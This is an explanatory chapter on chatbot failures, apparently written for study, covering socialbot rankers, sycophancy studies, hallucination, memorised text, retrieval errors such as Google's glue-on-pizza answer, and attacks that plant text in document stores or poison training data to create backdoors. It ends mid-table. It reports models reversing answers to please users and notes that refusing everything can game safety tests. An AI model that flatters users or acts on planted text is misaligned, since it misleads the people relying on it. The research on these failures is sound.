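More than half of the replies had something wrong with them, but very few were harmful. In one example in the paper, the reply to a user whose cat has thrown up on the couch is "did you get a new cat?" In this table, "hallucination" means mentioning something nobody has brought up or treating the user as having said something they hadn't. The word now usually refers to false claims about the world.

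The 1% rate for insults comes from a single reply in a sample of 100, so the true rate could be far below 1% or as high as 5%. Even 1% would be a lot for a bot that talks to thousands of people a day. Users' reactions are not a reliable way to detect faulty replies, since only 8 of the 53 drew an immediate complaint or an attempt to change the subject or leave. See and Manning expected a much larger model to make very different errors.

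### Training on preferences

Today's assistants are much larger, and they are also trained further after the base model is finished. A base model treats an instruction as text to continue, so it may follow "Explain how vaccines work" with another exam question. Instruction training teaches the model to respond to requests by using examples paired with good answers. Preference training then teaches it which of several answers people prefer.

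For preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b is

p(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If a calm objection to the remark about cyclists scores 2 and "Agreed, cyclists are a plague" scores 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose the objection 82% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies earn higher scores. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, as *From Tokens To Agents* explains. Either way, training can now penalize harmful replies. If the people comparing replies reject those that join in with an insult, the model becomes less likely to produce them, however common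 they were on the forum.

The effect on leading models has been large enough to make standard safety tests too easy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), earlier models had come close to the top score on the company's standard tests, so it built harder ones from real conversations in which its models were not yet giving ideal replies. GPT-6 Astra did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better on these cases. In the corresponding 2025 document for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reports that the model's fast version answered safely in 83.6% of the harassment cases and 89.7% of the hate cases, up from 68.3% and 74% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Because these are hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary conversation would be much lower.

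A model could also score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, responded harmlessly to single harmful requests at a high rate and refused harmless ones less often than most recent models.

Small open models are less reliable. In a stress test described in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four instruction-trained models with three to eight billion parameters gave toxic replies to between 34% and 40% of the prompts, which came from a collection about toxic language.

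Later training can also undo some of the improvement. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared open instruction-trained models with versions that developers had trained further to reason step by step. On 1,200 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the original models, 41.9% for versions trained on written examples of reasoning, and 31.4% for versions trained by reinforcement, which rewards good results. Instructing the models trained on examples to avoid toxic language barely helped, as they still scored 40.9%. The extra training was meant to improve reasoning, but it changed the same parameters that had kept the replies polite.

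### Agreement with the user

Preference training has its own weakness, because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. If they reward agreement often enough, the model learns to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, measured sycophancy with 600 everyday topics that have no agreed answer, such as choices about food, money and relationships. They asked a model 30 times whether something was good or bad, and kept the topic if at least 80% of the answers agreed. They then started a new conversation in which the user expressed the opposite preference and asked the same question another 30 times. The user gave no argument, so a changed answer could only serve to please the user. In the researchers' example, a model consistently says that cleaning up after pets is good, but says it is bad when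 the user expresses a dislike of doing it.

Across 17 models and about 290,000 replies, the rate of such reversals ranged from 5.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. None of the eight closed models exceeded 17.5%. Reversals were most common on education (39%) and less common on health (13%), where they could do more damage.

In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, more capable models gave in to users less. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes older research at Anthropic in which larger models were sometimes more sycophantic than smaller ones. Developers have known about the problem for several years and may have trained their best models against it, but the comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

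The topics in this test are mostly mild, and many have two defensible sides. False beliefs are a harder case. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which the user merely stated a wrong answer as an opinion. Models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, and the worst family did so 95.1%.

In the ToxiChat research, DialoGPT agreed with offensive comments because Reddit users did so. A modern assistant may instead side with a user whom Reddit users would have criticised. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* describes research on a Reddit forum where people recount a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters often told them that they were, whereas models of the GPT-4 generation tended to reassure them.

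Developers have an even stronger reason to make companion chatbots agreeable, since these offer friendship or romance. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The chatbots consistently mirrored and affirmed the user's emotions, and some conversations involved verbal abuse or self-harm. People tend to post their more remarkable chats, so the collection can't show how common such conversations were overall.

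### Answers the model cannot know

A model can also be wrong without any encouragement from the user. It is trained to predict probable next tokens, and after "The recommended dose is" the probable next token is a number. The number is likely to be right if the drug appeared often in the training data. The model will still produce a number for a drug that rarely appeared, in an equally fluent sentence, but that number is less likely to be right.

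One test for hallucination is to ask a model about events after its training data ended. Kini and colleagues did this with news questions from August to December 2025. Without a search tool, a model can only guess at the answers, so the honest reply is "I don't know". The models that had learned reasoning from written examples no longer separated questions they could answer from questions they couldn't. They declined 77.4% of the news questions, but they also declined 73.6% of questions about 2023, which their training data did cover, and answered almost none of those correctly. The models trained by reinforcement declined the unanswerable questions less often than the original models did.

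These are open models, and leading developers report progress. Anthropic found both hallucination and sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, over Sonnet 4.6. The two failures can arise together. Jiang and colleagues cite 2026 research by Lujain Ibrahim and others, who found that training a model to be warm and empathetic made it more sycophantic and less reliable.

### Repeating training text word for word

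A generative model usually writes new sentences, but it sometimes repeats passages from its training data. Small differences in token probability have a large effect on how likely it is to repeat a long passage. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 50%, the chance that sampling will produce exactly that passage is less than one in a quadrillion. At 90% per token it is about 0.5%, and at 99% it is 61%. When the same text appears many times in the training data, as a software licence or a famous song does, training can push the probabilities that high, so that the model in effect contains the passage.

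Trained models often repeat short strings of text from the web. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave that year's assistants ordinary tasks, such as writing a travel post or explaining something to a beginner. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the text was in strings of at least 50 characters that already existed on the web. Fifty characters is less than a line of print, and some of the matches were stock phrases. But people who wrote on the same subjects mostly had fewer matches, and more than half of their texts had none. Only about 2.5% of the assistants' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

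Aerni and colleagues had to search a large sample of the web because the companies had not published their training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, instead used three open models whose complete training data are public. When the models continued ordinary sentences, the longest run of text shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens, about the length of a short sentence. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. The models repeated much more when they wrote without a prompt, and most of the repeated text was licences, computer code and templates. These were base models, so the figures may not apply to assistants.

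Even rare copies can matter a great deal to the person who wrote the original. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. DW (2025) reported that ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics and that the court found them too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that the model contained the lyrics in reproducible form, which made it a copy under German law. The court considered what a model's numbers could produce and reached a different view from Scatter Lab, which had argued in 2021 that its trained model was harmless because it held only numbers.

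Copying is a safety concern when the copied text is private or dangerous. A model can repeat a phone number it has memorised, just as a retrieval system can return one from its store of old messages. The operator of a retrieval system can at least search the store for phone numbers beforehand. Checking a model's output for copies requires the training data, which most developers of even open models have not published.

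## Systems that rank stored and generated replies together

Most Alexa Prize teams built an ensemble, a group of modules that each propose a candidate reply. One module may search a store of news, another may fill in a hand-written template, and a third may run a generative model. Filters then delete some candidates, fixed priorities put certain modules ahead of others, and a ranker chooses among the rest. An ensemble can fail in every way that its modules can, and also in new ways when it chooses between them or joins their text.

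### How Alana chose a reply

Alana, Heriot-Watt University's socialbot from 2017, shows the usual arrangement. According to Papaioannou and colleagues, it had seven modules and went through these steps for each message:

1. Every module with something suitable proposes a candidate.
2. A filter deletes repeated news items and any candidate that contains profanity or consists of a single word.
3. Five modules have priority. Alana uses the first available candidate from, in this order, the quiz game, Factbot (facts, jokes and stories), the weather module, Persona, and Evi, Amazon's question-answering service.
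4. If none of these has a candidate, NewsBot comes next, provided the conversation is still about a story it has already mentioned.
5. Otherwise the ranker picks the highest-scoring candidate from the remaining modules, which are NewsBot and a chatbot in the style of ELIZA.
6. If there are no candidates left, Alana tells a random fun fact.

Everything Alana said came from stored text, rules or outside services.

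The order in step 3 affects safety. Persona held hand-written replies about Alana's tastes and replies to sexual and other inappropriate remarks. Because Persona had priority, the ranker could not choose a livelier reply instead. But Factbot came before Persona in the list, so if a user asked for a joke about a sensitive subject and Factbot had one, Alana would tell it even if Persona had a more careful answer.

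### A score with no term for harm

The ranker's formula, which the team set by hand, was

score = 0.25 × (t₀ + t₁ + t₂) + 0.25 × noun phrases + 3 × named entities − 0.25 × topic divergence

The noun phrases and named entities (names of people, places, teams and so on) are those that the candidate shares with the user's message. Topic divergence measures how far the candidate strays from the user's topic. Each t relates the candidate to one of the last three utterances:

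t = −0.2 × similarity to Alana's own remarks − 3 × repeated wording + 0.1 × similarity to the user's remarks − 0.24 × dullness + 0.2 × question + 0.1 × sentiment

Dullness is the candidate's resemblance to a list of replies such as "I don't know", and sentiment measures how positive its wording is.

Suppose a user says, "My brother won't stop talking about Arsenal", and the ranker has two candidates, one hostile and one friendly. The table gives invented values for each feature, with their effect on the score after the arrow. To keep the sum short, the values are the same for all three utterances, so each feature's total weight in t is three quarters of the number above.

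| Feature | Total weight | "Arsenal fans deserve a good kicking." | "He sounds really keen! Do you enjoy football too?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Alana's remarks | −0.15 | 0.2 → −0.030 | 0.2 → −0.030 |
| Repeated wording | −2.25 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Similarity to the user's remarks | 0.075 | 0.6 → 0.045 | 0.6 → 0.045 |
| Dullness | −0.18 | 0.1 → −0.018 | 0.1 → −0.018 |
| Question | 0.15 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.150 |
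| Sentiment | 0.075 | −0.6 → −0.045 | 0.8 → 0.060 |
| Shared noun phrases | 0.25 | 1 → 0.250 | 0 → 0 |
| Shared named entities | 3 | 1 → 3.000 | 0 → 0 |
| Topic divergence | −0.25 | 0.2 → −0.050 | 0.2 → −0.050 |
| **Score** | | **3.152** | **0.157** |

The threat easily ranks first because it repeats the club's name. The profanity filter would not delete it, since it contains no swear word.

Sentiment is the part of the formula closest to a measure of harm. It runs from −1 to 1, and going from the most hostile wording to the friendliest adds 0.15 points, a twentieth of what one shared name adds. A kind remark about Arsenal, with a sentiment of 0.8 and otherwise the same values as the threat, would score 3.257. But if the threat were phrased as a question, "Don't Arsenal fans deserve a good kicking?", it would gain 0.15 points, score 3.302 and win again.

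### Learning from star ratings

The team also trained a ranker to replace the formula. They first trained it on film dialogue, tweets and old chatbot logs, but it learned only to prefer text that resembled those collections. They then used Alana's own conversations with customers, labelling every reply as good if the conversation was rated 4 or 5 and bad if it was rated 1 or 2. After training on 60,000 dialogue instances from one month, the ranker classified 69.4% of a separate set correctly.

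These labels are crude. A cruel joke counted as good if the customer gave the whole conversation five stars, and a sensible refusal counted as bad if the customer was annoyed with the conversation overall.

Alana averaged a rating of 3.28 over 272 conversations with the trained ranker and 3.26 over 191 with the formula. These samples are far too small to support Papaioannou and colleagues' suggestion that training on customer feedback improves the system. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) reports a margin of error of at least 0.2 for each average rating when MILABOT, a rival from Montreal, was tested on groups of about 200 customers. If Alana's ratings varied as much, the margin for the difference between its two rankers would be about 0.28, which is 14 times the observed difference of 0.02. To reduce the margin to 0.02, the team would have needed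 more than 40,000 rated conversations with each ranker.

Even a statistically significant difference may not appear again in later trials. In MILABOT's first trial, one method of choosing replies had an average score of 3.15, significantly higher than the other five. In the second trial it scored 2.92, while one of those five scored 3.06. In the third trial, these two methods scored almost the same.

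### Why teams added generative models

*BYU-EVE*, by Fulda, Etchart and colleagues, describes EVE, Brigham Young University's socialbot in the 2018 contest. The team considered retrieval alone unworkable for open conversation because there were "simply too many conversational pathways". In their view, templates sounded repetitive and robotic, while generative models lacked coherence, consistency and often propriety. EVE used templates and retrieval for the time being, but in the long term the team wanted to control the content of each reply and leave only the wording to a neural network.

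EVE's ranker had some indirect protection against rudeness. The team rejected Reddit and Twitter as sources of example conversations because they contained insults, and offered students prizes for chatting with each other. This produced 90,000 messages with almost no offensive remarks. The ranker favoured candidates that resembled the way these conversations continued. However, its score gave the most weight to how much the developers trusted each module, and no part of the score measured harm.

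The ensembles of 2017 used very little generated text. Only one of MILABOT's 22 modules wrote word by word, and it was limited to follow-up questions that began with a set phrase. It proposed "How about the American family of it?" to a user with two rabbits. Most of the other modules used templates or retrieved text from sources such as Reddit, film subtitles and comments on news articles. When a user named Star Wars as a favourite film, a module that searched Reddit proposed "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby." Serban and colleagues noted that many users seemed to be children or teenagers.

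To train MILABOT's ranker, the team paid people for nearly 200,000 ratings of how appropriate a candidate reply was, from 1 to 5. The lowest mark covered both inappropriate replies and nonsensical ones. A slur and a meaningless "bye doggie" could therefore get the same mark, so the ranker could not learn that the slur was worse.

Stanford's Chirpy Cardinal gave neural generation a larger role. Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, point out that none of the top three bots in the previous contest had used it. Chirpy Cardinal chatted about everyday life using the small model whose errors See and Manning later counted, and used another model to rewrite facts. It had no trained ranker. Each module gave its own candidate one of five priority levels, and the bot chose the candidate with the highest level. The top level let a module interrupt all the others,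 for example to deal with an offensive remark.

The Stanford team still relied on stored text for opinions. It collected about 900,000 tweets in which people said that they liked or disliked something and why. The team then approved 1,012 of these reasons by hand, covering 109 uncontroversial topics such as animals and food. This let Chirpy Cardinal give opinions on those topics, but no others, without any risk that a model would invent an offensive one.

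Viola, from the University of Southern California, took most of its candidates from neural models. Cho, Shbita and colleagues (2021) report in *Viola* that Facebook's Blender supplied more of Viola's replies than any other module. A version of DialoGPT came second. It was trained partly on improvised comedy, in which actors accept whatever their partner says and build on it. Replying this way makes small talk lively, but it is dangerous when the user's remark is hateful or delusional. Cho and colleagues did not measure how often it caused harm.

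Viola had so many generated candidates that it depended heavily on its ranker. The team labelled about 60,000 candidates as good or bad and tested several rankers on some of them. Random choice picked a good candidate 54.9% of the time, and a ranker trained on other people's conversations did little better, at 58.2%. After the team trained it on Viola's conversations, using the bad candidates for each message as the wrong answers instead of random lines, the figure rose to 69.5%.

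The annotators judged whether a reply suited a friendly, unbiased bot, but they assumed that all factual claims were true, so they could label a friendly recommendation of a dangerous dose as good. A separate classifier removed offensive candidates before ranking but did not check facts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* that every team in the 2021 contest still chose among several candidate replies. Several teams had added neural generators for messages that their other modules could not handle. At the end of the semifinals, ratings were 4.1% lower than a year earlier. Generated text may not have caused the drop, because Amazon also reran the previous year's winner and its rating had fallen by 9.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that users had come to expect more, though the old bot's knowledge was also out of date. By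 the last contest, in 2023, ChatGPT had shown that a single large model could hold an open-ended conversation.

### Rewriting a stored reply

*Retrieve and Refine* (Weston, Dinan and Miller, 2018) combined retrieval and generation within a single reply. The method works like RAG, except that the generative model receives a stored reply from another conversation instead of documents. The model can copy, adapt or ignore this reply. Human judges preferred its replies to those produced by either retrieval or generation alone.

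Rewriting a stored reply can remove harm or make it worse. Suppose a chatbot retrieves advice about plant-food tablets, "Just add two more, you can't really overdo it," while talking to someone with sleeping pills. A good model could use the conversation to replace this with a warning, but a poor one might write, "Just take two more pills, you can't overdose." That reply fits the conversation better than the original and is more dangerous. Checking the stored replies beforehand would not have found it, and banning the original wording would not stop it.

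Chirpy Cardinal used a similar method for facts. A model rewrote passages from Wikipedia and Reddit in a chattier style, and the system chose the version that shared the most words with the original. The chosen version was still sometimes false or nonsensical.

Roller and colleagues compared retrieval, generation and retrieve-and-refine in 2020. In retrieve-and-refine, the generative model tended to ignore the retrieved reply, because in training it rarely resembled the reply a person had really given. They therefore replaced the retrieved reply with the real one in some training examples, which taught the model that copying could be useful. Judges then read pairs of conversations and said which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time, or which sounded more human. With small models and ordinary beam search, retrieval came first, retrieve-and-refine second and pure generation last.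 The generative system improved greatly with a larger model and a minimum reply length. Because the judges rated how appealing the chatbots were, not how safe, the comparison doesn't show which design produces fewer harmful replies.

### Failures of the mixture

An accurate ranker can still favour harmful replies if its training rewards engagement. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018) trained a later ranker for Alana using only conversation length, treating replies from long conversations as good and those from short ones as bad. When tested on pairs of replies, one that a user had praised with words like "that's pretty cool" and one drawn at random, the ranker chose the praised reply 87% of the time. The hand-set formula did so 47.8% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

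Length is therefore an easy but unreliable measure of what users enjoy. Longer conversations contained more complaints as well as more praise, and length had almost no correlation with star ratings (0.11). Training on length also favours agreement, even with a user's prejudices. If a user wants to rant about cyclists, agreeing will probably prolong the conversation, and objecting may end it.

In some of MILABOT's training, a reply earned no reward if the user's next message was negative. This discourages replies that upset the user, but not harmful replies that the user likes. Users' star ratings have the same weakness, and they also differ widely from outsiders' judgement. When Amazon asked outsiders to rate 930 conversations, they gave the top mark to 27, while the users had given it to 311. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.207.

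Fallbacks, the replies a system uses when it has nothing better, can also do harm, even if they are inoffensive on their own. One of Alana's fun facts was that Americans eat an estimated 18 acres of pizza a day, which nobody reviewing the stored replies would object to. But Alana also used a random fact when the filter had deleted every other candidate, which is most likely when the conversation is already about something unpleasant. If Persona had no rule for the message, a user who described an assault could get the pizza fact in reply.

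MILABOT's fallback was riskier. The contest rules did not allow bots to express political opinions, so one module compared each message with 315 trigger phrases and gave a stock answer when it found a match. Otherwise, it searched all the team's Reddit data and proposed a comment from there. A political question phrased in a way the team hadn't foreseen could therefore get the kind of reply the module was supposed to prevent. Neural fallbacks have a related problem, because the system relies on its least predictable module in the situations developers are least prepared for.

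Finally, pieces that are harmless separately can be harmful together. EVE could build a reply from an emotional reaction, an answer and an offer to continue, each from a different module and with its own score. Suppose a user says, "I'm in a great mood today! What's in the news?" One module reacts to the mood with "That's wonderful!" Another finds the headline "Three people died in a house fire this morning." A third offers, "Would you like to hear more like that?" Each piece suits the user's message, but together they present three deaths as good news. The joining rules that Fulda and colleagues list cover length and repetition, not whether the pieces fit together in meaning. Chirpy Cardinal also joined text from different modules, and chose the second part partly at random. A filter that checks candidates one at a time will miss this problem, so the system also needs to check the finished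 reply.

### Which module spoke

When an ensemble produces a bad reply, developers can use its log to trace where the text came from. Cho and colleagues print a sample conversation with the module listed beside each turn. The comedy-trained model produced "Ronaldo, he's not very good, but he has a lot of heart", while the question-answering service supplied the footballer Neymar's age. The team also used these records to compare the ratings of conversations in which each module had contributed, and removed its scripted news module during the semifinals because it did badly. A similar log could show whether the description of sex in Dastin's report was retrieved from a store or generated by a model.

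Engineers cannot always find the cause of a harmful reply from a log that records only which module produced it. If the module rewrote a stored text, they also need a record of both versions to see whether the problem was in the original or was added in the rewrite. If the module generated the reply from its parameters alone, they can use the log only to identify which model to retrain or switch off.

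## False and planted claims from retrieved documents

An ensemble chooses between stored and generated text, whereas a RAG system generates every reply from retrieved text. This reduces hallucination, but the model can also pass on mistakes, jokes and lies from the retrieved documents, often in more confident prose than the original.

### Errors at each step

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "My dog has eaten some raisins." The assistant asks how big the dog is, and the user replies, "Five kilos. Is that bad?" Raisins can poison dogs, so the assistant should advise calling a vet. A typical RAG system answers in four steps, and each can go wrong:

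1. Rewrite the query. A model turns the conversation into a search query, such as "raisins poisonous 5 kg dog". If the system searches for the last message alone, it may find pages about the ideal weight of small dogs.
2. Retrieve. The search returns the documents with the highest scores. The store may contain no good page on the subject, or the search may rank a forum post ("Mine ate a whole box and was fine") above a vet's advice.
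3. Select passages. The system cuts the documents into pieces and keeps a few. One piece may list "grapes, raisins, onions" without the heading, "Never give your dog these foods".
4. Write. The model may misread the passages or mix them up. Given one passage about raisins and another about carrots, it could write that raisins are harmless.

Later steps can rarely correct an earlier error. If the search finds only pages about the weight of dogs, the model has to answer from its parameters or reply that it found nothing useful.

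Retrieval is harder in conversation than in a search engine because people spread a question over several messages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares complete questions with the same questions revealed bit by bit. Every search method gave worse answers when the question was revealed bit by bit, and the method that did best on complete questions lost the most. Searching with only the current message reduced BM25's average loss from 6.5 to 3.6 points but didn't help the other methods.

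Lewis and colleagues expressed the second and fourth steps as probabilities. The search gives each document z a weight:

p(z | c) = exp(s(c, z)) / Σ exp(s(c, z′)), over the top k documents z′

Here s(c, z) is the inner product of the embeddings of the context and the document. If two documents score 3 and 2, their weights are 73% and 27%. The score measures how well a document matches the context, and the formula has no term for whether the document is true. A false page that closely matches the context therefore outweighs a true one that matches it less closely.

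The model can then combine the documents in two ways. It can write a complete reply from each document and average the probabilities, as in the formula given earlier for RAG. Or it can average at every token:

p(y | c) ≈ Π Σ p(z | c) × p(yᵢ | c, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

The symbol Π multiplies the results for all tokens i, and Σ again adds over the top k documents. Lewis and colleagues found this version better for writing quiz questions, which often combine two facts.

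It can also join things that do not belong together. Suppose the passages about raisins and carrots each have a weight of 0.5. With the raisin passage, the model begins with "Raisins" 90% of the time and continues with "are harmless" only 5% of the time (counting the two words as one token). With the carrot passage, these figures are 5% and 90%. Averaging over whole replies gives "Raisins are harmless" a probability of

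0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%

while averaging at every token gives it

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) × (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 22.6%

The sentence is now five times as likely, although neither passage supports it.

### How much retrieval helps

In an early test by Lewis and colleagues, raters compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, each with one question written with retrieval and one without. The raters judged the question written with retrieval more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the other in 7.1%.

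In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), Shuster, Poff and colleagues at Facebook tested the same idea on chatbots. They used conversations between two people, one of whom could consult Wikipedia, and had each system write the next reply. All the systems were based on BART, a small generative model, and most could search Wikipedia. Researchers from the lab judged 100 replies per system, all on topics missing from the training conversations. They marked whether each reply contained any correct knowledge and whether it contained anything false. The table gives the main results. "Fusion" is a method in which the model processes each document separately but uses all of them together when it writes.

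| System | Documents | Some correct knowledge | Some hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG, averaging whole replies | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG, averaging at every token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG, averaging at every token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| Fusion | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| Fusion | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% |

Even the worst system with retrieval hallucinated less than a third as often as the one without, a gap far too large to be chance. The token version's higher rate, 17.0% against 9.6%, fits the raisin example, but with only 100 replies from each version, that difference could be chance. The fusion system hallucinated more than twice as often with 25 documents as with 5, so the selection of passages matters as well as the search.

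The test's topics and document store both came from Wikipedia, which favoured retrieval because there was nearly always a good page to find. Even then, a correct copy of a page could be out of date. Without retrieval, BART wrote that the footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The fusion system gave the right year, 1977, but called Henry the current manager of Monaco, which was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they published.

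Newer models with web search have almost exhausted the easy tests. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 with web search reached 95.1%, and about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, therefore built a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked follow-up questions. The model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automatic judge then looked up the sources and read them in full. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support it. (For programming, the judge checked whether the suggested software and functions existed.)

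Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the test, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Anthropic has since released newer models. These rates aren't comparable with Facebook's, because Shuster and colleagues counted replies that contained any falsehood, whereas Fan and colleagues mostly counted single claims and deliberately looked for obscure subjects. Search reduced hallucinations in both studies, by about half on hard questions and by between two thirds and nine tenths on Wikipedia topics.

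Fan and colleagues' definition of hallucination deliberately excludes false claims that a model repeats accurately from a source, because those claims are still grounded in the source.

### Rocks and glue

In May 2024 Google released AI Overviews to all its users in the United States. These are short answers that a language model writes from search results and that appear above those results. Within days people were sharing bad answers. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, quotes an overview a reporter received, which read "Eating the right rocks can be good for you" and gave their minerals as the reason. Another advised users whose cheese slid off their pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce".

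The claim about rocks came from an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion* that a geology software maker had republished on its website. The claim about glue came from a joke in a Reddit comment posted about ten years earlier, according to 9to5Google.

Google responded in a blog post that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate, because the company built them to show only information backed up by top web results. Almost nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and hardly any serious page discusses the question. Google called this a "data void", a topic on which the web has little good material. The overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites that addressed the question. Google blamed the glue answer on sarcastic posts in discussion forums.

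The explanation is right that the rocks answer was not a hallucination in the usual sense, since a real page supported it. But *The Onion*'s readers know that its articles are jokes, and the overview repeated this one's claim as advice. The information that would have prevented the mistake was lost between the search and the reply, as it was when Alexa read out the penny challenge without the warning that followed it.

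A data void also cannot explain the advice to put glue on pizza. The web is full of pizza recipes, so good pages existed, and the system retrieved or selected the wrong one. The system's design contributed to both the glue and rock answers. A language model that answered from its parameters would probably have advised against eating rocks, because so much ordinary text treats them as inedible. Google had tied its model to the top search results to make it more accurate, but this made it depend on them even when they were bad.

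Google made more than a dozen changes, including trying to recognise nonsensical questions, limiting the use of satire and forum posts, and further restricting overviews on health questions. It also pointed out that some of the most alarming screenshots, including one about smoking during pregnancy, were fakes. By its own count, overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million different queries. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure does not measure how often overviews were simply wrong. Google compared the accuracy of overviews only with that of featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page above the results, and gave no accuracy rate for either.

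In June, a developer, Colin McMillen, searched Google for "how much glue to add to pizza" and again got a recommendation, this time drawn from news articles about the original mistake. Roytburg reports that one of the sources was *Business Insider*. The journalists had quoted the advice to make fun of it, but recipes don't address the question, so their articles filled the data void and became the best match a retrieval system could find. A day after *The Verge* confirmed the answer, 9to5Google could no longer reproduce it, so Google had probably switched off overviews for such searches.

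Roytburg compares this to "Google bombing", a prank of the 2000s. People linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography on so many websites that the page became Google's top result for the phrase. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody was trying to get the glue suggestion retrieved.

### Questions that suggest their answer

By 2026 Google was handling well-known false claims better. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, collected search results for a week in January on two subjects. One was "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft come from a secret programme to change the weather. The other was the 15-minute city, an urban planning idea that some people see as a plot to monitor and confine residents. They searched for each using both neutral queries and queries in the language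 of believers.

Overviews about chemtrails seldom mentioned the conspiracy theory. When a query implied a conspiracy theory about chemtrails or 15-minute cities, the overviews generally rejected it, but often did little more than call the claims misinformation. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The chemtrails theory is older, and Google had already demoted pages promoting it after criticism in 2015.

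Searching for "15 minute city segregation" produces a different overview from searching for "15-minute cities". A Google spokesperson explained that overviews are meant to match web content to the words in the query. This can lead them to confirm the user's suspicion. The agreement can come from the search rather than from training, as it does in a generative model, because pages that use the user's vocabulary are often written by people who share the user's beliefs.

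The 12.5% depends partly on the researchers' judgement. They object, for example, to an overview stating that critics focus on the "control aspect", "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". Some readers would call that an accurate description of the critics. The study also covers only two subjects, and the ordinary list of search results contained conspiracy videos too. But users can choose a source from a list, whereas an overview gives them one answer in Google's name. A court in Munich recently held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews.

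### Planting text in a store or in training data

Poisoning is deliberately planting text in a document store or in training data to change a system's replies. The joke about glue was different, because nobody wrote it to deceive a search engine. For planted text to work in a RAG system, the search has to retrieve it and the model has to base its reply on it.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) measured how much planted text it takes to make a system give a false answer. They chose questions and a false answer for each, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive, then added five texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones. They assumed an attacker who could not read the store or access the search model or the language model. On one standard set of questions, the system gave the false answer 97% of the time. Rewording the question and looking for unnatural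 text were not enough to stop the attack. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its attack worked even better, with only one planted text per question.

If the system retrieves five or ten passages, five planted texts can make up half or all of what the model receives, even though they are only about 0.0002% of a store of 2.7 million. The size of the store therefore gives little protection unless it also holds good pages that match the same question at least as well.

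The experiments probably overstate the danger to a large search engine, which also ranks pages by site reputation. The models tested, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old, and newer ones may be more likely to detect that an answer contradicts what they learned in training.

Poisoning the training data works differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to create a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger phrase. The intended reaction was harmless gibberish.

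Planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

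The two sets of experiments compare as follows:

| | Planted in a store | Planted in training data |
|---|---|---|
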